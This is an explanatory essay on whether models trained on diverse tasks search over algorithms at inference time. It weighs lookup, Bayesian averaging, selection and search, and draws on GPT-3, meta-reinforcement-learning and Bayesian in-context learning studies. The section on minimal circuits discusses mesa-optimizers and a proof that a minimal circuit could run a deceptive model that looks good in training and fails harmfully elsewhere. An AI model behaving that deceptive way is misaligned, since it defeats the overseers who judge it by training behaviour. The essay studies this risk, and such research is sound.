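# Do large models trained on diverse tasks learn to search over algorithms at inference time?

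## What it would mean for a model to search over algorithms

In-context learning is the ability of a trained sequence model to improve at a task using only information in its prompt, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. A user types a few worked examples and adds a new case, which the model often completes correctly. Researchers disagree about what happens inside the network during this process. The model may copy from the examples, or match them to a task from its training data. It may also search over algorithms, which means trying a procedure, checking it against the examples, and changing it until it works, roughly as a programmer would.

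### Next-token prediction and the forward pass

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position in a training text, the network outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The training algorithm, gradient descent, then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). So the objective doesn't specify any tasks, but it covers every training document that contains one, such as worked sums, bilingual word lists and tables with a pattern in them.

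Most of these networks are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (in GPT-3, a list of 12,288 numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions: a head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted mix of their contents, and adds the result to the current position's vector. A feed-forward block then transforms each position's vector separately. Both parts add to the vector and never overwrite it, so after layer ℓ

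$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}.$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel. An early layer can add a result to it for a much later layer to use, but the stream itself does no processing. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final position's vector into next-token probabilities.

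A forward pass is one run through the network's stack of layers. The number of layers is fixed (96 in GPT-3), no matter how hard the question is. Each layer can do many computations in parallel, but a computation that needs more sequential steps than the network has layers will not fit in one pass. To produce longer text, the software appends each new token to the prompt and runs the network again, so the text already written can carry intermediate results forward.

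### GPT-3 and the two loops of meta-learning

In-context learning drew wide attention with GPT-3, a model of 175 billion weights that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested without any weight updates. In one test they inserted random punctuation or spaces between the letters of a word and asked for the original. GPT-3 recovered 8% of the words from an instruction alone, 45% after one example, and 67% with a hundred examples in the prompt. When the letters were in rotated order, the scores ran from 4% to 22% to 38%. (It could not reverse a word at all, under any of the three conditions.)

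Such puzzles are rare on the web, and Brown and colleagues took the gains as a sign that the model learns these tasks at test time, though they conceded that they could not confirm the puzzles were absent from the training data. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 scored 80% with examples, and a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 test problems. This rules out a memorised list of answers, but GPT-3 may have memorised a procedure, since the web is full of explanations of how to add. Brown and colleagues recognised this problem and left open whether few-shot learning acquires new tasks from scratch or only recognises old ones, noting that where it falls between the two might differ from task to task.

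They described the process as meta-learning, which means training across many tasks so that the system learns new tasks quickly. An outer loop of gradient descent slowly changes the weights over an enormous number of texts. An inner loop runs within a single prompt, where the weights stay fixed and only the activations, the temporary vectors in the residual stream, adapt. Labelled examples are the best-studied trigger for this adaptation, though Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, count any context that improves later predictions, including instructions and role-play.

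Gradient descent, not a programmer, produces the algorithm that a language model uses to learn from its prompt. This inner algorithm need not resemble gradient descent. The review *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that it can have a different learning rate, a different updating procedure, or biases that the training algorithm lacks. Knowing how developers trained a model therefore tells us very little about how it learns from a prompt.

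### Four routes to an answer

For the prompt 1→3, 2→5, 3→7, 4→?, copying the output of the nearest example gives 7, and fitting a straight line gives 9. Both are candidate algorithms, meaning procedures that could turn the prompt into a prediction. A model might arrive at its answer in at least four ways.

Lookup means matching the query to a stored or prompted item and copying what is attached to it. If the model matches only against the prompt, the nearest item to 4 is 3, so it answers 7. But the weights also store material from training, which includes tables of 2x+1 and many runs of the odd numbers 3, 5, 7, 9. A network that matches the prompt to one of these and copies the continuation will answer 9 without fitting anything.

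Bayesian averaging weights the predictions of known tasks by how well each explains the prompt:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{task}}P(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt})\;P(\text{answer}\mid\text{task},\text{prompt}).$$

Suppose training contained three tasks: 2x+1 in 60% of cases, 2ˣ+1 in 30%, and the list of odd primes (3, 5, 7, 11) in 10%. All three fit the first two examples in the prompt. The third example, 7, rules out 2ˣ+1, which would give 9. The remaining tasks are still in a six-to-one ratio, so the answer 9 gets a probability of 86% and the answer 11 gets 14%. A model that had to output a single number under a squared-error penalty would return the mean, about 9.3, which none of the tasks produces.

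The prior shares determine which rules get more weight when several fit the data equally well. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, which most people continue with 5 but a certain fourth-degree polynomial continues with 29. Both rules fit perfectly, and only a prior preference for the simpler one favours 5. The paper also shows that the weighted average is the best possible predictor when tasks come from a fixed mixture and the penalty is the usual one for next-token prediction. Training therefore pushes a network towards making the same predictions as the weighted average, whether or not it computes the sum explicitly.

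Algorithm selection is a choice, made from the prompt, among a fixed set of procedures already present in the weights. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, constructed transformers that do this in two ways, and both carry over to the running example. A network can test the data first: the outputs rise by 2 each time, which points to line-fitting. Or it can run its procedures and validate them afterwards. Hold back 3→7 and use the other two examples. Nearest-example copying predicts 5 for the held-back case, and the line predicts 7. The line wins, and at 4 it gives 9. A selector equipped with line-fitting can handle 17x−4 even if no training text ever contained that rule. (So can an averager whose known tasks include every possible line, which is one reason the boundary between the two blurs in practice.)

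Algorithm search needs three parts:

- candidates that are not fixed in advance, so that the model builds or alters them during inference;
- a score for each candidate, computed from the prompt;
- a choice or a revision that depends on the score.

In the example, a search might begin with "add 2", which correctly maps 1 to 3 but maps 2 to 4 instead of 5. It might then try "double", which gives 2, 4 and 6, each too small by one. That constant error suggests "double, then add 1", which fits all three examples and gives 9 for the input 4. If the candidates came from a fixed list, the same process would be selection. Without the third part, the model would test a guess but not use the result.

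Search over algorithms is narrower than the best-known definition of internal optimization. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimizer. The possibilities can be outputs or plans, so a network that searched over chess moves would qualify even if it used the same method on every board. A network that fits a line to data by adjusting a slope and an intercept, step by step, until the error shrinks is harder to classify. It optimizes, and each trial line is in a sense a new candidate, but it searches over only two numbers and its procedure stays the same throughout. To search over algorithms, a network must also be able to change the form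 of the procedure.

### Telling the four apart

All four routes can end at 9, so the answer alone cannot reveal which one a model took. Hubinger and colleagues make the general point with a bottle cap. It keeps water in the bottle very well, yet it runs no optimization; a human designer did the searching beforehand. Being an optimizer is, on their account, a property of internal structure and not of input-output behaviour. The same caution applies to tasks that seem to demand search. Brown and colleagues remark that unscrambling an anagram requires some search for the right word, and GPT-3 did solve 40% of their easier anagrams, but a score of that kind does not show how the network found the words. (Nor would a search for a word be a search for a procedure.)

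Errors on new kinds of task are more informative. Imagine a model trained only on straight lines, and a long prompt that follows the rule "double the odd numbers, add ten to the even ones". An averager over lines will produce some compromise line. A selector will use whichever of its procedures does least badly. A search with doubling, adding and a test for evenness among its building blocks could assemble the rule. In his MIT thesis, *Inference-Time Learning Algorithms of Language Models*, Akyurek (2025) reports that language models do significantly worse on counterfactual variants of tasks they normally perform well. (A counterfactual variant of the running example would put all numbers in base nine, where the correct answer is 10.) Such a drop is more consistent with recall than with a general search, but it is weak evidence, because a search with too few steps or the wrong building blocks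 would also fail on these prompts.

Another test uses an ambiguous prompt. If the example is cut down to 1→3, 4→?, then "add 2" gives 6, 2x+1 gives 9, and "triple" gives 12. An averager should spread its probability over these answers according to how common each rule was in training. Experimenters who control the training data can calculate the exact split and compare it with the model's output. A system that commits to one candidate should put nearly all its probability on one answer. But a search that scores several candidates, prefers short rules and hedges between them can look just like an averager with a prior in favour of short rules.

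The remaining evidence is inside the network. If a model searched in the way described above, its activations should have represented "add 2" and its wrong prediction before a better candidate replaced it. Researchers can look for such traces of rejected candidates. A causal intervention, in which they change an internal activation and measure the effect on the output, would give stronger evidence. If raising the score of "add 2" changes the answer from 9 to 6, the score was part of the computation. Even this would not distinguish search from selection, since a selector that runs its whole menu in parallel also produces rejected candidates. Evidence for search must also show that the model constructed the candidates for that prompt.

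A model that searches should also do better with more computation, because it can try more candidates. Extra layers, or room to write out intermediate text, should help most on prompts whose rule is hard to find, while a lookup that has already found its match should gain little. But iterative fitting also benefits from depth. In one of Bai and colleagues' constructions, a transformer with L+1 layers approximates L steps of gradient descent. A gain from depth is therefore evidence of search only if the model uses the extra steps to try new procedures rather than refine the fit of one it already has.

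Researchers have taken four positions on these possibilities. Hubinger and colleagues argue that diverse tasks favour models that search internally. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) similarly argues that memorising becomes too inefficient on varied data and gives way to more generic learning algorithms. Theorists of meta-learning such as Ortega and colleagues hold that models average over the tasks they trained on, a view that Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) apply to language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Interpretability researchers who trace individual computations often find lookup, as Gao and Gao (2026) do for sentence labelling in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, which covers three models of three to four billion weights. The fourth position places search in written reasoning, the text a model produces before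 its answer. It can draw on Hubinger and colleagues' observation that a system able to save and recall intermediate results has more time to complete an optimization.

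## The case that diverse training produces search over algorithms

The argument that varied training leads to search starts from the fact that a network has a finite number of weights, so it can store only so many separate solutions. Each new kind of task adds another solution to store, whereas a procedure that works out solutions from the prompt takes up the same space however many tasks there are. With enough tasks, the procedure needs less space than the solutions. Training favors whatever predicts best within the available weights, so it should settle on the procedure. Proponents conclude that this procedure is a search, and most of the dispute is about that conclusion.

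### Storing solutions or storing a way to find them

Suppose each stored solution takes up s bits of a network's capacity, and a general procedure takes up G bits once. Then N stored solutions cost Ns bits, and the procedure is cheaper as soon as

$$N > \frac{G}{s}.$$

If, for illustration, each task's solution takes 100 bits to store and the search procedure takes a million, memorising the solutions takes fewer bits until there are 10,000 tasks. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a network trained on a few hundred tasks to learn to search.

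*The Scaling Hypothesis* describes the same process as a competition inside the network. Branwen pictures a large model as an ensemble of many sub-models, of which the memorising ones learn fastest. Branwen guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general algorithm for addition would need, so memorising works better early in training. But web text contains far more arithmetic than that. A sub-model that stored all of it would become very large, and eventually the simplest sub-model that predicts the data is one that adds. Branwen then applies the same reasoning to learning algorithms. When the texts contain many algorithms that vary slightly from sample to sample, learning each one separately is hard, and a sub-model with a more generic learning algorithm does better. On this account, GPT-3 learned such an algorithm, while GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights,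 was too small or too briefly trained to do so.

Branwen also lists ways this could have failed. A model might spend all its training on ever finer surface regularities, or need more text than exists before the abstract ones become useful. And a "generic learning algorithm" need not be a search. The essay describes what such models learn as amortized Bayesian inference, in which training does the hard part of the inference in advance and the network then produces the result directly.

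### When training should favour an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues argue for search in particular. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the space of possible policies (rules that assign actions to situations), so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. They suppose that good performance on a task requires some minimum number of bits. The training algorithm can supply them in advance by tuning the network, or the network can supply them while it runs. In 2019 developers used far more computation to train most models than to run them, so Hubinger and colleagues expected those models to be bundles of tuned heuristics.

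Diversity changes the balance. Suppose an environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy, and the training algorithm has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of search whenever it runs. It must divide the remainder among the N situations, while the search applies in full to whichever situation comes up. Training should therefore pick

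$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x\right].$$

If P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², each extra bit of search is harder to build than the last, and the best amount of search is N/2 bits. With two situations, that means 1 bit of search and about 5,000 bits of tuning per situation. With 100 situations, it means 50 bits of search and 75 bits of tuning per situation, for a total of 125, compared with 100 from tuning alone. With 200 situations, the whole budget goes into search, which yields 100 bits per situation, compared with 50 from tuning alone.

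Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call this a toy model, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that the situations have nothing in common. If one piece of tuning helps in all of them, training does not have to divide its effort and the advantage of search shrinks. The model also assumes that the amount of optimization needed to build a search, f(x), does not depend on the environment. A commenter on the forum version called this plainly false. Finding the longest path through a graph is hard in general but easy if the graph has no loops, so a solver that uses the absence of loops beats one that doesn't, and training has to build that in. A coauthor conceded that f(x) is only approximately independent of the environment.

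A second argument in the paper is that training tends to favour simple networks, and a search can be a compressed form of a complicated policy. A program that solves any maze is shorter than a list of every turn through one very long maze, so a training algorithm with a strong enough preference for short descriptions might produce a general maze-solver from a single maze. The effect should be largest where the details vary but the high-level features stay the same. Go has an enormous number of positions, for example, and one method of looking ahead works well on all of them. Random noise has no such features, so it can't be compressed this way. Natural text is presumably closer to Go, though it is much harder to say which single method would work for all of it.

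Training can produce a compact solution only if gradient descent can find it, a condition Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, nearly all of which have to reduce the error, and a partly formed search algorithm may not reduce it at all. Hubinger and colleagues also expect a penalty on running time to work against search, because training can save time by computing good heuristics beforehand. A transformer's fixed number of layers rules out long sequential searches within a single forward pass, even those that few weights could encode. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

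### Minimal circuits

A circuit here is a set of logic gates wired together without loops, and the minimal circuit for a task is the smallest one that performs well enough. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already asked in *Open question* whether minimal circuits are free of "daemons", by which Christiano meant systems that predict well only because this serves some goal of their own. A minimal circuit wastes no computation, so one might hope that it has no ulterior goals either. Soon after the 2019 paper, Evan Hubinger argued against this hope, starting from a claim about diverse tasks.

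A set of tasks might all have the form "classify this image according to this training data", with different training data each time. If there are only a few tasks, the smallest circuit that solves them is probably a lookup table. But the table grows with every task, while a learning algorithm does the same amount of computation on each. Hubinger argued that past some number of tasks, the smallest circuit finds a good model for the training data it is given and then runs that model. This would be close to a search over algorithms, since each candidate model is a procedure for classifying images.

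The proof turns the whole set into one task. Let V_T(π) be the expected reward of policy π on task T, and let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average reward over the n tasks in the set reaches some threshold B. Now define a new task T* that begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random and then continues exactly as that task would. The expected reward on T* is

$$V_{T^*}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}V_{T_i}(\pi),$$

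so a circuit reaches B on the new task exactly when it reaches an average of B on the old ones. The smallest circuit for T* is therefore π_learn. Suppose that on one of the original tasks, the model that π_learn finds is deceptive, meaning roughly that it looks good in training and fails harmfully elsewhere. T* includes that task, so there is a single task whose minimal circuit behaves deceptively.

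This can happen because the fastest search does not necessarily find the fastest model. The circuit as a whole is minimal when it uses the least computation to find a model that scores well, and that model may be large or unsafe. Any safety that comes with being minimal applies to the circuit that does the searching, not to the model it finds.

In the discussion that followed, one reader observed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive". The same argument works for any property. For example, if π_learn outputs an even number on one of the tasks, then so does the minimal circuit for T*. The proof also doesn't use the assumption that π_learn searches. Hubinger agreed that the result generalises, and said the details about search were meant to make the premises plausible. So the reduction is not evidence that minimal circuits search, because that claim is a premise and needs separate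 support.

Rohin Shah, an AI researcher then finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, doubted this, arguing that if the demand for speed removes any computation a circuit can do without, it should also replace the search with its result. A program could use nested if-statements to check which task it faces, then run a stored policy for that task. Hubinger replied that no table can cover a task like finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function (a bowl-shaped one, with no false bottoms), because there are infinitely many such functions, and that something like gradient descent is plausibly the fastest method. Even with a large finite set, finding the right entry in a giant table takes work. Shah accepted that other methods would outperform a table on an infinite set, but expected the best one to be a combination of very good heuristics that solve the problem directly, since general-purpose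 optimization is very inefficient on inputs with any reasonable structure.

Each of them seems right about some families of functions. If every function in the set is a parabola ax² + bx + c that opens upwards, the minimum is at x = −b/(2a), and a circuit that can read a and b needs only one division to find it. If the functions follow no common formula and the circuit can only measure height and slope at individual points, it has to use the result at one point to choose the next. More tasks favour the second method only if they lack the structure that the formula relies on, so adding more parabolas of the same kind would make no difference. Even the second method, like fitting a line step by step, is optimization but not a search over algorithms.

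The number of steps in the search also matters. In a 2020 debate on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, estimated roughly when a minimal circuit would use search instead of a lookup table. A table for inputs of n bits may need 2ⁿ entries. A circuit has no loops, so each step of a search needs its own gates, and a circuit for a search that takes 2ⁿ steps would be about as large as the table. By this estimate, minimal circuits search only when the search takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps.

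### Agents that keep learning after training stops

The experiments that prompted much of the 2020 debate used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small network on two-armed bandits. A two-armed bandit is a choice between two levers, each with an unknown probability of giving a reward, so a player must split the trials between finding the better lever and using it. The network had 48 recurrent units, which served as its memory by passing their state from one trial to the next. In each episode, the network played a new pair of levers for 100 trials, and its inputs included its last action and the resulting reward.

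After 20,000 episodes, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new bandits. It lost less reward than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index method, which is optimal for this problem. When they removed the reward from the inputs, performance fell to chance. *RL²* (2016) reports a similar result, with a network that performed nearly as well on new bandits as the best human-designed algorithms. Neither network's weights changed during testing, so both adapted to the new bandits through their activations.

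*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) proposed that the brain works in a similar way, with dopamine slowly training the prefrontal cortex to become a fast learner itself. The paper's simulations included a version of a classic experiment on monkeys. The agent sees two unfamiliar images, one of which earns a reward, and then sees the same pair several more times with the positions shuffled. After training, with its weights frozen, the agent was shown entirely new images. It guessed the first time it saw a pair and then chose the rewarded image wherever it appeared.

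The inner learner could differ a great deal from the algorithm that trained it. Wang and colleagues set the learning rate in training to 0.00005. On bandits that alternated between stable and volatile periods, the network's weights were frozen, but it behaved like a learner whose rate was orders of magnitude higher, and it learned faster in the volatile periods, as people do. About 37% of its units tracked the volatility. A network trained on pairs of levers whose reward probabilities added up to one found the better lever faster than a network trained on independent levers, because in its training a loss on one lever was evidence that the other was better.

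Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind neuroscientist who co-wrote the paper, thought the effect would appear in any system that has a memory and is trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. "In a sense, you can't avoid this happening", he said in remarks quoted in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. A widely read forum post, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, presented the results as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce mesa-optimization.

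Shah objected in the comments that the results follow from elementary theory. The best policy for a bandit has to depend on past rewards, because the player cannot otherwise know which lever is better. Reinforcement learning tends to find near-optimal policies for the problems it trains on, so it will find one that depends on past rewards. Shah accepted calling this a learned learning algorithm, but thought the results provided about zero evidence that the weights encode a search, since they concerned only behaviour. Hubinger agreed that they revealed nothing about internal structure, even though the 2019 paper had described these experiments as the closest existing research to mesa-optimization.

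Another commenter suggested that a crude rule might suffice, such as choosing the recently more rewarding option 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Branwen replied that such a rule is suboptimal, and that researchers in the field believe the networks track the statistics an ideal Bayesian player would need. Ortega and colleagues see meta-learning the same way. For independent levers, those statistics are just four counts, the number of pulls and payouts for each lever. If the left lever has paid 7 times out of 10 and the right one 2 times out of 4, and every payout probability was equally likely at the start, the expected payouts are 8/12 and 3/6. A network can update the counts after every trial while still using one fixed procedure.

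The post's author had a better reply, citing an experiment in Wang and colleagues' 2016 paper that was designed to test whether an agent plans ahead with an internal model or learns from reward alone. The results pointed to planning, which sounds like search. An agent in the *RL²* line of work also quickly found its way out of new mazes, which is hard to explain without some kind of search. Shah replied that if "search" is broad enough to cover all such cases, then any generally intelligent agent trained by reinforcement learning is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment can make that more or less likely. On the narrower meaning, Shah had already argued that a network may have memorised what good behaviour looks like, and that behaviour in the training environment alone cannot rule this out. This seems correct, but the same results cannot rule out search either.

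Two other papers, one from before the debate and one from after it, fit Shah's reading of the bandit results. *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) trains a recurrent network in much the same way. It describes the network first as a learned reinforcement learning algorithm, then as an ordinary policy for a problem where the current task is hidden, and both descriptions fit. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) leaves the recurrent part untrained and trains only the components around it. The resulting agents still performed competitively across varied tasks with hidden information. The trained components could still compute something elaborate, but adapting from history clearly does not require training to build a learning algorithm into the recurrent dynamics.

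### Search and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski argues that Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer covers selection processes but leaves out control processes. A selection process can examine many options and keep the best, while a control process has only its current course, which it keeps correcting. *Control vs Selection*, a later essay, illustrates the difference with two ways of finding a target. A heat-seeking missile steers towards more heat until it arrives. A device that could teleport its user to any point in space and back would let the user sample many places and then choose one.

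A bandit network that adjusts its estimates after each reward is easy to describe as a controller. Demski at first counted the Botvinick results as significant evidence for mesa-optimization in existing systems, but during the 2020 debate came to see them as only a small amount of evidence. Demski used the example of a weather-prediction model to show how learning can appear without any inner search. If rain always lasts exactly two days, the model learns a fixed fact. If rain becomes more likely the longer it has lasted, the model's forecasts improve with every rainy day in its input, although its weights are frozen. If the patterns drift, and sometimes alternate or repeat in cycles, a model that follows all of them starts to resemble a general-purpose learner. The model does not have to compare candidate procedures in any of these cases.

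Demski did think that at some level of complexity, one general method of adapting might be easier to learn than all the particular adaptations. This is the storage argument applied to adaptation instead of search. Demski also asked why people saw inner optimization in the reinforcement learners but not in GPT-3, which also improves while its weights are frozen. GPT-3 has no recurrent memory, but it can reread the whole prompt for each new token and so reconstruct whatever it worked out earlier.

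One participant in the Botvinick discussion pointed out that a system might approximate search quite well using only control-like parts, much as well-tuned linear estimates can solve many problems that otherwise call for calculus. If so, a network could behave like a search over a wide range of tasks without containing one, and its behaviour would differ from a search's only on tasks outside that range.

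### From a general procedure to search

The storage argument gives good reason to expect that a network will contain some general procedure if its training is varied enough and the training algorithm can find the solution, but that procedure need not be a search. For example, two points on a straight line, 1→3 and 2→5, fix the slope at (5 − 3)/(2 − 1) = 2 and the intercept at 3 − 2 = 1. This calculation works for every line, takes almost no space to store and gives the answer without testing alternative lines. Training on a million different lines would favour it over both a table of lines and a search.

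Search has its clearest advantage where answers are easy to check and no shortcut leads to them. One commenter on the forum version of Hubinger and colleagues' paper held that heuristics alone can reach any level of performance, even in chess. The commenter expected AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, to play very well without the tree search that its programmers wrote for looking ahead. One of the authors believed that without this search it would play at about the level of an International Master, strong but no longer superhuman, and suspected that the network does some searching of its own.

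Another reader offered a game in which heuristics seem useless. Two players take turns adding A or B to a string, and after each turn the string is replaced with the output of SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. The first player wins if the result after ten turns begins with a 1. Working through the possible continuations appears to be the only way to play well. The defender of heuristics accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted to having no definition of "realistic".

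The same reader noted that search generalises well only if the system can tell what its options are, what each would lead to and how good that would be. In the hashing game, the rules supply all of this. A prompt with worked examples supplies part of it, since a model can score a candidate procedure by running it on the examples. The weights have to supply the candidates and the ways of altering them. The case for search over algorithms therefore requires more than diverse training data. It assumes that enough of the text poses problems on which building and testing procedures works better than both recall and direct calculation, within the number of steps the network has.

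## The case that models average over the tasks they were trained on

The case for averaging starts from the training objective and derives what the best possible predictor must output, whatever happens inside the network. That output is the Bayesian average over the training tasks. On this view, in-context learning changes how much weight each task gets in that average. The argument requires no assumption about which problems search helps solve.

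### Why the weighted average has the lowest loss

Suppose each training sequence arises in two steps. A task ν comes up with probability w(ν), and the task then produces a sequence x with probability ν(x). The network receives only the sequence. Across all tasks, x appears with probability

$$\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(x).$$

If the network gives the sequence probability ρ(x), its log loss is −log₂ ρ(x). The average loss is then

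$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_x \nu(x)\,[-\log_2\rho(x)]=\sum_x \xi(x)\,[-\log_2\rho(x)]=H(\xi)+D(\xi\,\|\,\rho).$$

H(ξ), the entropy of the data, is the same for every network. D(ξ‖ρ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, counts the extra bits that come from using ρ in place of ξ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree, so no network can beat ρ = ξ. A language model predicts one token at a time, and dividing the probability of the longer sequence by that of the shorter one gives its best next-token prediction:

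$$\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid x_{<t})\;\nu(x_t\mid x_{<t}),\qquad w(\nu\mid x_{<t})=\frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{<t})}{\xi(x_{<t})}.$$

This is Bayesian averaging, with the training frequencies as the prior, as Ortega and colleagues derived it for meta-learning.

For example, two tasks might be equally common in training, one with tosses of a fair coin and the other with tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the biased coin by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each tail multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

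| Tosses so far | Weight on fair coin | Weight on biased coin | Predicted chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| H | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| HH | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| HHH | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| HHHT | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

Each toss updates the weights of both coins at once, and with a thousand coins it would update all thousand weights in the same way. This doesn't resemble a search, because the predictor never picks one coin, tests it and then moves on to another.

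A model can sometimes average over tasks without keeping a weight for each one. If a coin's bias could be anything between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many tasks, but counts of heads and tails are enough to average over them, as with the levers of a bandit. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 20 units on sequences of ten such tosses and plotted its memory states. The states formed a grid very similar to the one the two counts would produce. This is some evidence about what happens inside a network, but this family of tasks is very simple, and most families have no comparable formula for the average.

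The average also adapts quickly. Since ξ(x) is at least w(ν)ν(x), its total log loss exceeds that of a predictor given the task in advance by at most log₂(1/w(ν)) bits. For a task that makes up one in a million training sequences, the excess is at most about 20 bits, however long the sequence.

This argument describes the predictor that minimizes the loss. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives two conditions for a network to reach that minimum: the network must be able to represent the average, and training must converge fully. The derivation also does not determine predictions on sequences that have zero probability in training, because those sequences contribute nothing to the loss.

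### Documents as tasks

Web text isn't divided into tasks, so to apply the idea to language models, Xie and colleagues suppose that each document has a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, which gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the format from the earlier sentences. Given a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, it can infer the same format and continue with "Polish".

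Prompts don't look like the documents a model is trained on. In a biography, "German" is followed by an occupation and rarely by another person's name, so the jumps between examples in a prompt can mislead the model about the concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the average still converges on the right concept as examples are added, provided that each example gives more information about the concept than the jumps can obscure. Longer examples help because their inputs are also evidence about the concept. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the concept behind the prompt appeared in training.

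To test this, they generated 1,000 documents from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. Transformers trained on these documents improved with more examples in the prompt, but those trained on a single concept or on random transitions between tokens did not. In-context learning also failed on prompts from five new concepts. Averaging predicts that failure, but so does the storage argument for search, because five concepts are far too few for a general procedure to save space.

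Another of their results fits the theory poorly. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, a recurrent network had slightly higher loss on held-out documents than a 12-layer transformer (1.44 against 1.42), yet it answered 96% of the prompts correctly, compared with 85% for the transformer. Evidently, a network's loss on ordinary documents doesn't reliably predict how closely it follows the average on prompts, which are unusual documents.

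### Comparing a network with the exact average

With synthetic tasks, researchers can calculate the Bayesian average and check a network against it. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer on 12.8 million prompts. Each prompt contained slightly noisy examples of one function of five inputs. In half of the prompts, the output was a weighted sum of the inputs. In the other half, each input first went through tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens large values.

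On 1,000 new prompts, the mean squared difference between the network's predictions and the exact average was below 0.01. Wakayama and Suzuki also compared the network with an "oracle", a Bayesian predictor told in advance which family the function came from. After three or four examples, the network predicted almost as well as the oracle. Their theory explains this by showing that the weight on the wrong families shrinks exponentially if each example favours the true family on average. Once one family has nearly all the weight, averaging over families gives the same answer as choosing one, so the result is equally consistent with a network that selects between fitted procedures.

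The two families were also easy to tell apart, because the coefficients centred on 3 in one and −3 in the other, so the output usually rose with the inputs in one and fell in the other. A harder experiment had three families and several noise levels. At the lowest noise level, after five examples, the squared error was 0.156 for the network, 0.109 for the exact average and 0.013 for the oracle. The wrong families had only 0.1% of the weight on average, but a few badly misjudged prompts can produce most of the error. At the highest noise level, the errors were 0.338, 0.317 and 0.314, respectively. The network followed the exact average at both noise levels, though less closely at the lowest, where a clear gap to the oracle remained.

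The "provably" in the title needs qualification because the proof that training approaches the average covers only a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, with a finite number of task families. For ordinary transformers, the support is experimental.

### Averaging over every program

An averager seems limited to the tasks in its training data. Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, removes this limit by making the list of tasks as long as it can be. It includes every sequence that a computer program can generate, and it gives a program p that is ℓ(p) bits long the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)):

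$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,\text{output of }p\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

A 10-bit program thus gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. To predict the next symbol, the method takes the programs that have matched the sequence so far and compares the total weight of those predicting each symbol. Suppose an N-bit program generated the sequence, and a predictor always picks the symbol with the most weight. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight but never the program that generated the sequence, so the predictor makes at most N mistakes. Such an averager could learn a rule like "double the odd numbers, add ten to the even ones" without any training on it, and it could learn anything else from a prompt that a search over algorithms could.

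In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train networks towards this ideal. They generated random programs in a language with only seven instructions, ran each for 1,000 steps, and trained several kinds of network to predict up to 256 symbols of output. Larger networks predicted better, and all the networks did worse on the outputs of longer programs. They also beat a benchmark based on the length of the program behind each sequence, though Grau-Moya and colleagues describe that benchmark as loose.

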